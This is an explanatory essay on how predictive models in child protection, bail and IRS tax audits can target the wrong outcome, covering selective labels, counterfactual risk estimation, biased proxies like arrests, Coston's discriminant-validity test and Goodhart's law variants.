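Suppose a child-protection agency receives reports about 100 families of type A and 100 of type B. Its staff have learned from experience that type A families are in more danger, so they investigate most type A families and no type B families. Investigated families receive help that greatly reduces the risk.

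| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm if left alone | 50% | 25% |
| Risk of harm if investigated | 10% | – |
| Share investigated | 80% | 0% |
| Recorded harm | 18% | 25% |

The 18% is a weighted average of the two groups of type A families: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%. A model trained on the records will rank B above A. It will be accurate about the past, but an agency that followed it would move its investigators away from the families they were helping most. If the agency stopped investigating type A families, harm among them would rise from 18% to 50%.

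The staff need to know what will happen to a family if they do nothing. This is a *counterfactual target*, meaning the outcome under one stated decision, whatever the agency actually decided. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, write *Y* for the recorded outcome, *Y*⁰ for the outcome without intervention, and *X* for the facts known about a case. For each *X*, an ordinary model estimates the average *Y*, and a counterfactual model estimates the average *Y*⁰. The simplest way to build a counterfactual model is to train it only on cases the agency left alone. In the example, 10 of the 20 type A families left alone came to harm, so the model estimates their risk at 50% and correctly ranks them above type B.

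This correction depends on three assumptions:

- Investigating one family does not change what happens to another.
- The agency sometimes left every kind of family alone. If it had investigated all the type A families, it would have no record of how they fare without help. Type B causes no difficulty, because the model needs only the outcome without intervention.
- The data include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome.

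Nobody can test the last assumption from the records. Suppose staff could tell from the phone call which type A families were coping, and left alone the 20 safest, whose risk was only 20%. The other 80 would have had a risk of 57.5%, so the average for type A is still 50%. But the counterfactual model learns only from the 20 safe families, so it estimates the risk for all of type A at 20% and ranks B above A again. The agency could start recording what staff hear on the phone. It could also calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to reverse the ranking, and ask experienced staff whether a difference of that size is plausible.

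Testing a counterfactual model also takes care, because the recorded outcomes include families whom the agency helped. One remedy is to give more weight to cases that resemble the missing ones. Each type A family had a one-in-five chance of escaping investigation, so each one left alone counts five times, and 10 cases of harm stand for 50. Coston and colleagues combine this weighting with a model's predictions by averaging the following quantity over all cases:

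*s*₀(*X*) + [(1 − *T*) ÷ (1 − *π*(*X*))] × (*Y* − *s*₀(*X*))

Here *s*₀(*X*) is the predicted risk without intervention, *T* is 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it did not, and *π*(*X*) is the chance of investigation. Suppose the predicted risk for type A is 30%, which is wrong. That implies 30 cases of harm in 100 families, and 6 among the 20 that were left alone, but those 20 had 10. Each family left alone stands for five, so the shortfall of 4 becomes 20 cases, which brings the total to the correct 50. Statisticians call the method *doubly robust* because it gives the right answer if either the predicted risks or the chances of investigation are right. It still needs the three assumptions.

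Coston and colleagues tried this on more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using another call within six months as the outcome. The ordinary model looked better than the counterfactual one when judged against the recorded outcomes, but worse under the doubly robust test. Since nobody could know what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, the researchers also compared both models with social workers' later decisions. The county was already investigating half the calls. If it had used the ordinary model to choose that half, it would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which a child later went into care. With the counterfactual model, it would have screened out 27% of them.

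They also checked how well each model ranked investigated cases by whether the child went into care. The ordinary model scored 0.48, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from chance, and the counterfactual model scored 0.62. Even 0.62 is modest. Taking a child into care is itself an official decision, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a model has found the children in most danger. But the ordinary model did no better than chance on the cases that most worried social workers, so it is a poor guide to whom they should investigate.

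The researchers thought their third assumption might be reasonable because the data contained most of what staff used. Interviews described in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the department's review of research on its own tool, provide some evidence against this. In them, hotline staff explained how they build a story from the details of an allegation. Some of those details may affect both the decision and the child's safety without reaching the model.

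The effects of past interventions can also make a fair model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every boy who attends passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise too many false alarms about boys. If the school adjusted the model to remove this apparent bias, it could take tutors away from boys who need them. In experiments, methods that equalised a standard fairness measure across groups sometimes increased the imbalance in its counterfactual version.

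### Bail and arrest

Child protection staff need to know the risk if they do nothing, and a judge deciding on bail needs to know the risk if the defendant is released. The counterfactual target for bail is therefore the outcome under release, which is not recorded for people who were jailed. Judges may also have jailed people for reasons not recorded in the file. Guerdan and colleagues list Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail decisions as a documented case of hidden information, selection bias and mismeasured outcomes.

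Differences between judges can supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of those 60 miss their hearing. A lenient judge releases the same kinds of people and 20 more, and 20 of the 80 miss their hearing. The extra 20 defendants therefore account for 8 missed hearings, a rate of 40%. This estimate works even if nobody knows what the judges noticed in court, but it assumes that the two judges see similar defendants and rank them in a similar way. It gives no information about the 20 defendants the lenient judge keeps in jail.

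Judges also have goals that a model may leave out. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of missing the hearing and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime, while another has a 10% chance of missing it and an 8% chance of violence. A model trained to predict missed hearings will favour releasing the second. A judge who releases the first will look mistaken in any test based on missed hearings, even if the aim was to prevent violence. Researchers call this *omitted payoff bias*, and it can make a model appear to beat human judgement because the comparison covers only one of several goals. To check for it, an analyst can list the judges' other goals and measure how the model's choices would affect each one. The list should include the defendant's liberty, which has value even when the risk is high.

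If the court wants to predict crime, it has a further problem, because arrest records misstate offending. Coston and colleagues cite a large body of research that finds racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates. Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two groups commit another crime, and the police arrest 75% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded re-arrest rates will be 30% and 20%, so a model trained on them will rate the first group as one and a half times as dangerous. Counting only arrests that end in conviction doesn't remove this difference, and it makes the data depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts as well.

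*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, examines whether violent crimes escape this problem by studying race and the likelihood of arrest. Guerdan and colleagues cite it as evidence of measurement error in the courts. Fogliato had earlier worked on a way to calculate how much error a label can contain before a finding about fairness stops being reliable. In the example, the two groups offend at the same rate if the police are one and a half times as likely to arrest an offender from the first group. If people who know local policing find that ratio believable, developers can't conclude from the arrest records that either group is more dangerous.

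### What child-protection tools predict

Hotline staff in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool applies mainly to neglect. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* explains that neglect cases range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, and that Pennsylvania investigates physical and sexual abuse separately. The tool uses records such as past child-protection cases, jail and mental health services to produce a score from 1 to 20.

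The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. But the model predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal from home in that time. A child can suffer serious harm that nobody reports, or that does not lead to removal. A judge may also remove a child who could have stayed safely at home with more help. A removal enters the records only after someone calls the hotline, staff investigate and a court agrees.

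The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again after staff had decided not to investigate. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains why the developers dropped this target. High scores could come from custody disputes, in which people call repeatedly about the same matter. Black children were also more over-represented in calls than at any later stage, and a check against hospital records suggested that this target added nothing useful to the other target.

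Removal was probably the better measure of serious harm, but its record is more selective. The county can see whether someone calls again about any family, but it usually sees a removal only after an investigation. The developers therefore trained the second version on 45,801 of their 82,211 records, leaving out the 44% in which staff had not investigated. As a result, the score estimates the risk of placement if staff investigate, which is how the Allegheny County Department of Human Services defined it in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). Staff who are deciding whether to investigate need to know the risk if they don't. Removals could not supply that answer, so Coston and colleagues used repeat calls in their own test. The county could not have used the simple counterfactual correction with removal as its measure of harm.

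The tool now influences its own future data. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the default is to investigate when the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home. The default is not to investigate when the score is 12 or less and no child in the home is under seven. Supervisors can override both defaults. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't directly sway a decision to remove a child, which helps protect the label. But the score still affects which families are investigated, and therefore which removals later versions can learn from.

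The developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, acknowledged that the model might predict how the system responds to a family instead of the child's underlying risk. To test this, they linked the scores to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The table shows the odds of each kind of hospital visit after a high-risk referral, as a multiple of the odds after other referrals. It includes cancer as a control because a score for neglect should not predict it.

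| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

These data are useful because a doctor's record of an injury doesn't depend on a court's decision to remove a child. They show that the score has some connection with real harm. The developers also concluded that the tool was identifying only children at risk of abuse-related injuries, because the overall link between the score and cancer was weak. But among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was slightly higher than the one for abusive injury. This may be chance, since cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but it makes the claim of a specific link with abuse much less secure. The score also predicted injury less well for Black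 children, and much neglect may never lead to a hospital visit.

Critics worry mainly about bias, secrecy and surveillance. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports that the Associated Press found potential problems with bias and transparency in 2022, and that the US Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising the tool in 2023. The county replied that the tool seemed to have reduced racial disparities and that staff made the final decisions. Its 2024 review cites an analysis in which the gap between investigation rates for Black and White children with the highest scores fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is a later paper from this research. Two of its three writers helped to develop the tool, though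 that alone is no reason to reject the result. A bigger limitation is that the comparison uses the tool's scores, and children with equal scores have a similar predicted chance of removal but may not be in equal danger.

The county's best argument is that its staff did badly without the tool. NCJA quotes Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, as saying that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". According to the county's review, staff before 2016 investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here is again the tool's prediction of removal, so these figures show how often staff disagreed with the model, but not which of them was right. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado is more useful on this point because it also tracked children's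 injuries.

New York City's model is harder to assess. Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an investigation by an advocacy newsletter, reports that the model uses 279 variables and that nobody tells families, their lawyers or even caseworkers that it exists. A list of inputs doesn't reveal what a model predicts. If the target is a finding of abuse by the city's own investigators, the label is selective in the same way as Allegheny's. If it is an injury recorded by a hospital, the city's decisions still affect the label through the help families receive, but not through which families it investigates.

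### The federal pilots of 2026

More states will soon have to choose such targets. In May 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) announced $6 million for pilot projects. According to *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), models could steer low-risk families away from the system, reducing unnecessary entries into foster care, and direct staff quickly to children in serious danger. ACF's funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offers ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 over three years and invites projects on hotline decisions, flagging high-risk investigations, staff workloads and matching children with foster families. Tulsa Today's *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026) reports that Oklahoma won one of the awards, with pilots due to start on 30 September.

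The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) makes the case for automated models, describing them as more accurate than the forms that most caseworkers fill in by hand. A Californian comparison cited in Allegheny's review gives some support for this. Of the children whom a model put in the top 7% for risk, 74.9% later entered foster care, against 50.3% of an equal-sized group chosen with a manual tool. The model's group also had more repeat reports and more confirmed allegations. The model was clearly better at predicting which children the child-protection system would deal with again. It may also have been better at finding children in danger, but these figures can't show whether it was, because all three outcomes come from the system's own records.

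The notice requires each state to monitor its model and plan how it will adjust the weights of the variables and check the thresholds for action. This can keep a model accurate for its target, but adjusting the weights will not make a model that predicts removal predict harm instead. The programme also supports a national goal of one available foster home for every child who needs one. States can move towards that goal by recruiting more foster families or by removing fewer children. If a state changes its removal policy, older records will reflect a standard that courts and caseworkers no longer apply, and a model trained on them will be out of date from the start.

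### Questions to ask about the data

Coston and colleagues warn that yes-or-no checklists encourage teams to assume that a model will go ahead and to dismiss concerns. They propose open questions about whether a model is suitable at all. The list below draws on their questions and on the cases above. A checker should ask for written answers before anyone trains a model.

1. If an oracle could tell staff one thing about each person's future, what would they ask? Which recorded outcome comes closest, and for whom would the two answers differ most?
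2. Who had to notice, report, investigate or approve something before this outcome could enter the records?
3. How many past cases have no recorded outcome, and how do they differ from the rest? Could the organisation make some decisions at random to fill the gap, as tax offices do with random audits?
4. Did earlier decisions change the outcome? Do staff need to know the risk if they act, or the risk if they don't?
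5. For each kind of case, how often did earlier staff take the decision whose outcome the model should predict?
6. What did those staff see or hear that is missing from the data?
7. What else were they trying to achieve, and how would the model's choices affect those goals?
8. How large would the errors in the label have to be to reverse the ranking of two groups? Do people who know the work find errors of that size believable?
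9. What has changed since the records began? In Allegheny, changes to the recording of welfare benefits and mental health diagnoses forced the developers to drop many variables from the second version.
10. Does anyone outside the organisation, such as a hospital, record an outcome that is closer to the goal?

The first question works best if the team then imagines a model that predicts its chosen target perfectly. Guerdan and colleagues call this the *Oracle Test*. Any worry that remains, such as one about children who are harmed but never enter care, concerns the target, so a more accurate model won't remove it.

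Some answers should delay or end a project. If staff relied heavily on phone calls that nobody documented, the agency can record what callers say for a year and then check the data again. If it has always investigated a certain kind of family, its records can't show what happens to such families without an investigation, and deliberately not investigating some of them to find out could endanger children. A model should not score those families, and staff who already investigate all of them don't need a score.

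## Testing before use whether the model predicts the wrong thing

A checker can use written answers about the target and the data to identify where a gap is likely, but not how large it is or whom it affects. To find out more before it uses a model, an agency with a random sample of thoroughly examined cases can simulate whom it would select under each possible target. An agency with only ordinary records can still test whether the model predicts something it shouldn't.

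### Tax audits by race

The most detailed simulation of this kind concerns the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (final version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, February 2025), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,627 ordinary audits that followed. They also had 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014, in which the IRS checks randomly chosen returns almost line by line. Ordinary audits have selective labels, because they reveal errors only on the returns selected for audit. The random audits show how common each kind of error is among all filers.

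The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. They then calculated the difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. In the weighted method, they counted a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. In the straight-line method, they fitted a line to audit rates at different probabilities and compared its values at 0% and 100%.

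A small example shows why they needed both methods. In this example, two neighbourhoods have equal populations, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black, and an analyst knows these shares but not any resident's race. In the mostly Black neighbourhood, the IRS audits 3.3% of Black residents and 1.3% of the rest. In the other, it audits 3.0% and 1.0%. The true gap between the two groups is 2.18 percentage points. The weighted method gives only 0.90, because it counts everyone partly towards both groups, which shrinks the measured gap. The straight-line method gives 2.50, because it attributes to race the higher audit rates that both groups face in the mostly Black neighbourhood.

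The true gap will lie between the two estimates if, as in the example, Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black, and audit rates rise with that probability among people of the same race. The researchers confirmed both conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter records, which include self-reported race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others.

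Much of the disparity involved the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is *refundable*, so the government pays out whatever remains after it has cancelled a person's tax bill. The IRS audited 1.45% of EITC claimants and 0.31% of everyone else. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that explained only about a fifth of the disparity. The difference in audit rates between Black and other claimants explained 70% to 73%, though other ways of dividing up the total put this share between 32% and 83%. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Computers select most EITC returns without using race, so deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause. The IRS also audited Black claimants at higher rates than others who had underreported similar amounts, so the amount owed does not by itself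 explain the difference.

### Simulating rival targets

Elzayn and colleagues suspected that the audit selection program was targeting the wrong thing. Public documents describe the Dependent Database, the main program for selecting Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns for audit, as a way to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits. Claimants can also underpay by hiding income, which the program isn't designed to look for.

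They treated the EITC claimants in the random audits as a miniature population and selected returns from it under two targets, overclaimed refundable credits and total underreported tax. For each target, they first ranked returns by the true amount that the research audit had found. No tax office could do this, but it shows the effect of each target if predictions were perfect. They then trained a model to predict the amount from information available before an audit and ranked the returns by its predictions. They ran the simulations at audit rates from 0.1% to 3%. The table gives the results at 1.45%, the actual rate for EITC claimants.

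| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

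Changing the target reverses the order of the two groups. These rates come from the weighted method, and the straight-line method gives the same pattern with larger gaps.

The reason is that Black and other claimants tend to make different mistakes. To claim a child for the EITC, a taxpayer must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year. The research audits found an ineligible dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers didn't investigate why, but they suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, since someone who helps to support an unmarried partner's child often can't claim that child. Other claimants run businesses and report so little of their income that they appear to qualify for a credit meant for poorer people. About 2% of non-Black claimants and 1% of Black claimants had unreported business income in the top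 tenth of such amounts.

Suppose one person wrongly claims a nephew and receives $5,000 too much in credits. Another hides business income, and so receives $3,000 too much in credits and avoids $15,000 in tax. A program that looks for overclaimed credits will rank the first person higher, but one that looks for all underreported tax will rank the second higher. The law limits the size of a credit (the maximum EITC was $6,143 in 2014) but there is no such limit on how much income a person can hide, so the largest debts belong mostly to people with businesses.

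Comparing audits selected by true and predicted amounts of overclaimed credit separates the effect of the target from the effect of bad predictions. When audits were selected by true amounts, the audit rate for Black claimants was 1.08 percentage points higher than for others. The gap grew to 1.75 points with predicted amounts, close to the real gap of 1.96. Prediction errors therefore made the disparity worse, and missing data may be one cause. The birth records that the IRS uses to check claims for children are more likely to lack the father's details when the claimant is Black. The Treasury subcommittee's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) also lists missing parental data among the causes the IRS had identified. Better records could reduce this part of the disparity, but not the part that comes from the target.

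The IRS keeps its selection formula confidential, so the simulation can't prove exactly how the real system produced its results. Still, the imitation based on predicted credits produced a similar disparity, and real audits followed its predictions closely, much more so than predictions of total underreported tax.

### The target as a policy choice

Overclaimed credits cost the government money, and officials may have good reasons to pursue them. The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement and House Republicans agreed to keep funding the credit. The law requires the IRS to measure improper payments, but according to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress doesn't require it to prioritise overclaimed credits over other underpayment.

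Political pressure on this measure continues. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. An official who has to explain that figure has a reason to keep looking for overclaimed credits, even if the same effort would recover more money elsewhere.

Choosing total underreported tax as the target is also a policy decision. It directs audits towards the largest debts, which suits a government that wants revenue. Another government might care more about deterring small frauds or sparing honest people an audit. Officials can use the simulation to see what each target would produce, but they still have to decide which outcome they want.

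They also need to know the cost. An ordinary audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $369.70 in staff time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC audits. Selecting returns by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted overclaims would raise the share of business returns among those audited from 3% to 93%, which would raise the average cost per audit from about $33 to about $345. Each audit would find an average of about $4,200 more in underreported tax, far more than the extra cost, although the IRS would not collect all of it.

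The IRS would still need more staff hours, or would have to carry out fewer audits. When the researchers held the share of business returns at its current level, targeting total tax still selected fewer Black claimants than the IRS does now, but the reduction was smaller. A tax office that lacks the staff for many business audits could therefore still make some progress.

### What the IRS has done since

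The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the agency, later reviewed its response in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). It reported that the division that handles most EITC audits began 183,607 of them in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, a fall of 53%, while more than doubling its other audits. The cut spared many Black claimants an audit, but halving everyone's chance of an audit doesn't change the ratio between two groups. To change that ratio among EITC claimants, the IRS would have to choose returns differently.

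The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two pilots. One uses machine learning to find claimants who don't qualify for credits, so it keeps much the same target but may predict it better. The other looks for incorrect business expenses on returns that claim refundable credits. This is a closer test of the Stanford-led researchers' proposal, and auditing by post saves money. Neither pilot had produced results by May 2025. TIGTA also found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, so it hadn't decided what result would count as success.

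Staff cuts have since made expensive audits harder to carry out. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS had 17,517 workers in auditing and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in the 2024 fiscal year. Sahadi (2026), in *What are your chances of being audited*, writes that wider use of AI could increase the number of audits by post, which usually concern one or two specific items on a return. If the IRS relies on these cheap audits, it may go back to checking mostly credits, regardless of the results of its pilots.

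TIGTA later examined five AI systems that the IRS uses to help select its work. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, two had no written impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality tests. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026. Officials could use these assessments to record why they chose a target and which alternatives they tested.

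### Why a fairness check can pass the wrong target

Before the new pilots, the IRS judged the Dependent Database mainly by its *no-change rate*, the percentage of audits that bring in no extra money. A low rate is supposed to mean that the agency is auditing people who made errors. But *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, points out that the IRS also counts an audit as a "change" if the taxpayer doesn't reply. IRS officials told the GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply than others.

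Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in each of two groups. In group A, 80 made errors, 10 were correct but never replied, and 10 proved they were correct. In group B, 60 made errors, 30 were correct but never replied, and 10 proved it. The no-change rate, which counts only people who proved they were correct, is 10% for both groups, so a fairness check that compares these rates would show no difference. Yet the IRS has wrongly taken money from 30 people in group B and only 10 in group A. The IRS also uses past results to plan future audits, so it could select people who resemble those who didn't reply.

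More sophisticated fairness checks have the same weakness if they count errors against the target, as in the health-cost case. In the tax simulation, selecting people by their true overclaimed credits made no errors against that target, so it would pass any such check. It still audited Black claimants at almost twice the rate of others, while selecting people by their true total underreported tax produced the opposite result.

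GAO recommended that the IRS exclude audits that ended because of a missing or insufficient reply when it calculates no-change rates, and that it also consider measures such as the revenue protected. The IRS agreed to all six recommendations. GAO still lists them as open, though its latest updates are from January 2025.

### A test of what a model predicts

Few agencies have thousands of random audits to check a model against. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) offers a test that needs less. A model has *discriminant validity* if it predicts the intended outcome better than outcomes it should not be predicting. The psychologists Donald Campbell, later known for Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske described the idea in 1959. A depression questionnaire, for example, lacks discriminant validity if it identifies anxious people just as well as depressed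 ones.

The test compares recorded outcomes in five steps:

1. Name at least one *permissible* outcome, which is a reasonable stand-in for the goal, and one *impermissible* outcome, which the model should not be predicting. Each must have a yes-or-no answer.
2. Calibrate the score to each outcome separately, using cases set aside for this purpose. The usual formula is probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*A* × score + *B*)), with *A* and *B* fitted afresh for each outcome. The same score might then mean a 70% chance of good grades and a 50% chance of being a woman.
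3. On the remaining cases, calculate how far each probability was from the truth. This is the *loss*. If the student in step 2 is a woman who gets good grades, her squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for grades and (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 for gender.
4. Subtract the permissible loss from the impermissible one. The difference here is 0.16, and a positive number means that the model did better on grades.
5. Test whether the differences across all cases are reliably positive. Coston uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. The model passes if a result this favourable would be unlikely for a model that predicted the impermissible outcome at least as well.

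If there are several permissible outcomes, the checker ranks all the losses for each person, from the best-predicted outcome to the worst. The model passes if the impermissible outcome has a clearly worse average rank than random shuffling would give it. But a model can pass even if it predicts the impermissible outcome better than a permissible one. With three permissible outcomes, the expected rank under random shuffling is 2.5. A model that always predicted gender better than one of them but worse than the other two would give gender a rank of 3 and pass. The checker should therefore also compare the impermissible outcome with each permissible one separately.

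Running many tests makes it more likely that a bad model will pass one by luck, so Coston tightens the threshold as the number of tests grows. With four tests and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest *p*-value must be no more than 0.0125. The checker should list every model and outcome before starting, because otherwise a team could keep changing its model until one version happened to pass.

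### Law-school admissions

Coston tried the test on records of American law students. An imaginary admissions office wants to know which applicants will do well, so it trains a model to predict from admission-test scores and undergraduate grades whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes are first-year grades, grades over the whole course and passing the bar exam, which lawyers need to practise. The impermissible outcomes are gender and race, with race recorded only as white or not white.

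The model passed easily for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students although nobody had trained the model to predict it. Coston also tested a model trained to hide information about race from a second model that tried to recover it, but the model trained to hide race did not pass for race either.

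Without calibration, both models would have passed the test for race, because their raw predictions were poor estimates of race even though they contained a good deal of information about it. Those predictions averaged around 50%, since half of students have above-median grades, while 93% of the students were white.

Coston presents calibration as a way to keep such differences in base rates from distorting the result, but some distortion remains. After calibration, a model that has no information about the students gives each of them a 93% chance of being white, and its average squared error is 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.07. For above-median grades, it gives everyone a 50% chance and has an error of 0.25. A useless model will therefore appear to predict race better than grades. The figure of 91% for race is close to the 93% of students who were white, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

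A further test in the same paper supports this concern. Coston used high family income, which applied to about 8% of applicants, as the impermissible outcome. The model did not pass, even though it could hardly distinguish applicants with high family incomes from the rest, scoring only 0.54 on the usual ranking measure, where chance gives 0.5. Its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, roughly the proportion of applicants without high incomes.

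On the ranking measure, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, the model scored 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar exam and 0.63 for first-year grades. The worry about race is therefore well founded, but the result for family income is probably an artefact. A checker could avoid the problem by comparing how much the model's loss for each outcome improves on the loss from guessing the average.

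Even a sound result about race would not mean that the model uses race directly. Test scores and grades reflect unequal schooling, so any model built from them is likely to have some connection with race. The test checks whether that connection is stronger than the model's connection with success at law school, which is what the admissions office wants to predict.

### Predicting re-arrest

Coston also used data from Broward County, Florida, to test COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. Age is a legitimate input to such a score, but a court would learn little from a complicated score that mainly identified young people.

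COMPAS did not pass for age, with a *p*-value of almost 1, and narrowly failed for race, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Standard measures would have been confusing, because COMPAS scored 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race on the ranking measure, which could support either conclusion. Base rates may also have affected the age result, since people under 25 made up only a third of even the highest-scoring tenth.

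Passing the test for race would not have made COMPAS a good measure of crime, because arrest records misstate offending. Coston chose re-arrest only to illustrate the method and warns against building models on it. The labels also cover only defendants whom judges released, so even a clear pass would apply only to similar defendants.

### Why a failure to pass is inconclusive

Coston designed the test to make false reassurance rare. If a model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one, it should pass no more than 5% of the time. The test doesn't limit how often good models fail, and many of them will fail when the sample is small.

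Suppose a regulator tests 100 bad models and 100 good ones on small samples. About 95 of the bad models don't pass, as intended, but the samples are so small that only 40 of the good models pass. Of the about 155 models that don't pass, 60 are good, so the regulator can't conclude that a particular model is bad just because it didn't pass.

Coston recommends that a team whose model doesn't pass first test it on more data. If it still doesn't pass with a large sample, the team should ask whether another recorded outcome is closer to the goal, because training on that outcome may solve the problem. A model that is adjusted until it passes is likely to pass only by luck. The team may also have to accept that nobody can predict the intended outcome from the information available.

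### Choosing a test

| | Simulating rival targets | Coston's test |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A random sample of cases, all examined thoroughly | Existing scores, with at least one permissible and one impermissible outcome for each person |
| Cost | High, unless the sample already exists | Low, mostly the time needed to agree on the outcomes |
| Result | Whom each target would select, and what staff would find | A pass, or no conclusion |
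| Gaps it can miss | Errors that thorough examination doesn't uncover, and goals nobody measures | Wrong targets that nobody named, and faults in the permissible outcomes |

The IRS carries out about 13,500 to 15,500 research audits a year. For an EITC return without much business income, a research audit costs about $264 in staff time, compared with $23 for an ordinary audit, and honest taxpayers have to answer questions too. The sample must also be large. If a tax office audits 1.45% of returns, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 145 that the simulation would select, and a few unusual returns could change the result. The IRS already collected random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Many benefit agencies recheck random cases for similar reasons and could use them in the same way.

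Almost any agency has the resources to run Coston's test, but the test can compare only outcomes that somebody thought to include. A team checking the health-cost tool might have named high spending as the permissible outcome and race as the impermissible one. The tool predicted spending well and might easily have passed. To expose the gap, the team would have had to name illness as the permissible outcome and spending as the impermissible one, so it would already have had to suspect the problem. A team can take candidates for the impermissible outcome from the design-stage screening table, where each row names an outcome that the model might be predicting by mistake.

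An agency with a random sample can use it for both tests, which removes the problem of selective labels from Coston's test. Agencies in some fields will never have such a sample. A tax office can audit people at random, but no court would release defendants at random to find out which of them commit crimes.

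## Estimating when further optimisation starts to do harm

A model can pass its tests before use and still do harm later if the agency using it optimises the proxy harder. For example, the agency may act on only the top 1% of scores instead of the top 10%, or spend years moving staff and money to raise one figure. An analyst can predict some of the effects, but they depend on the kind of error in the proxy and on what the agency can change.

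### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. The last column of the table lists what someone would need in order to anticipate each one.

| Variant | What happens | Example | Needed to foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors | A basketball team that recruits on height alone gets some tall people who play badly | The size of the error |
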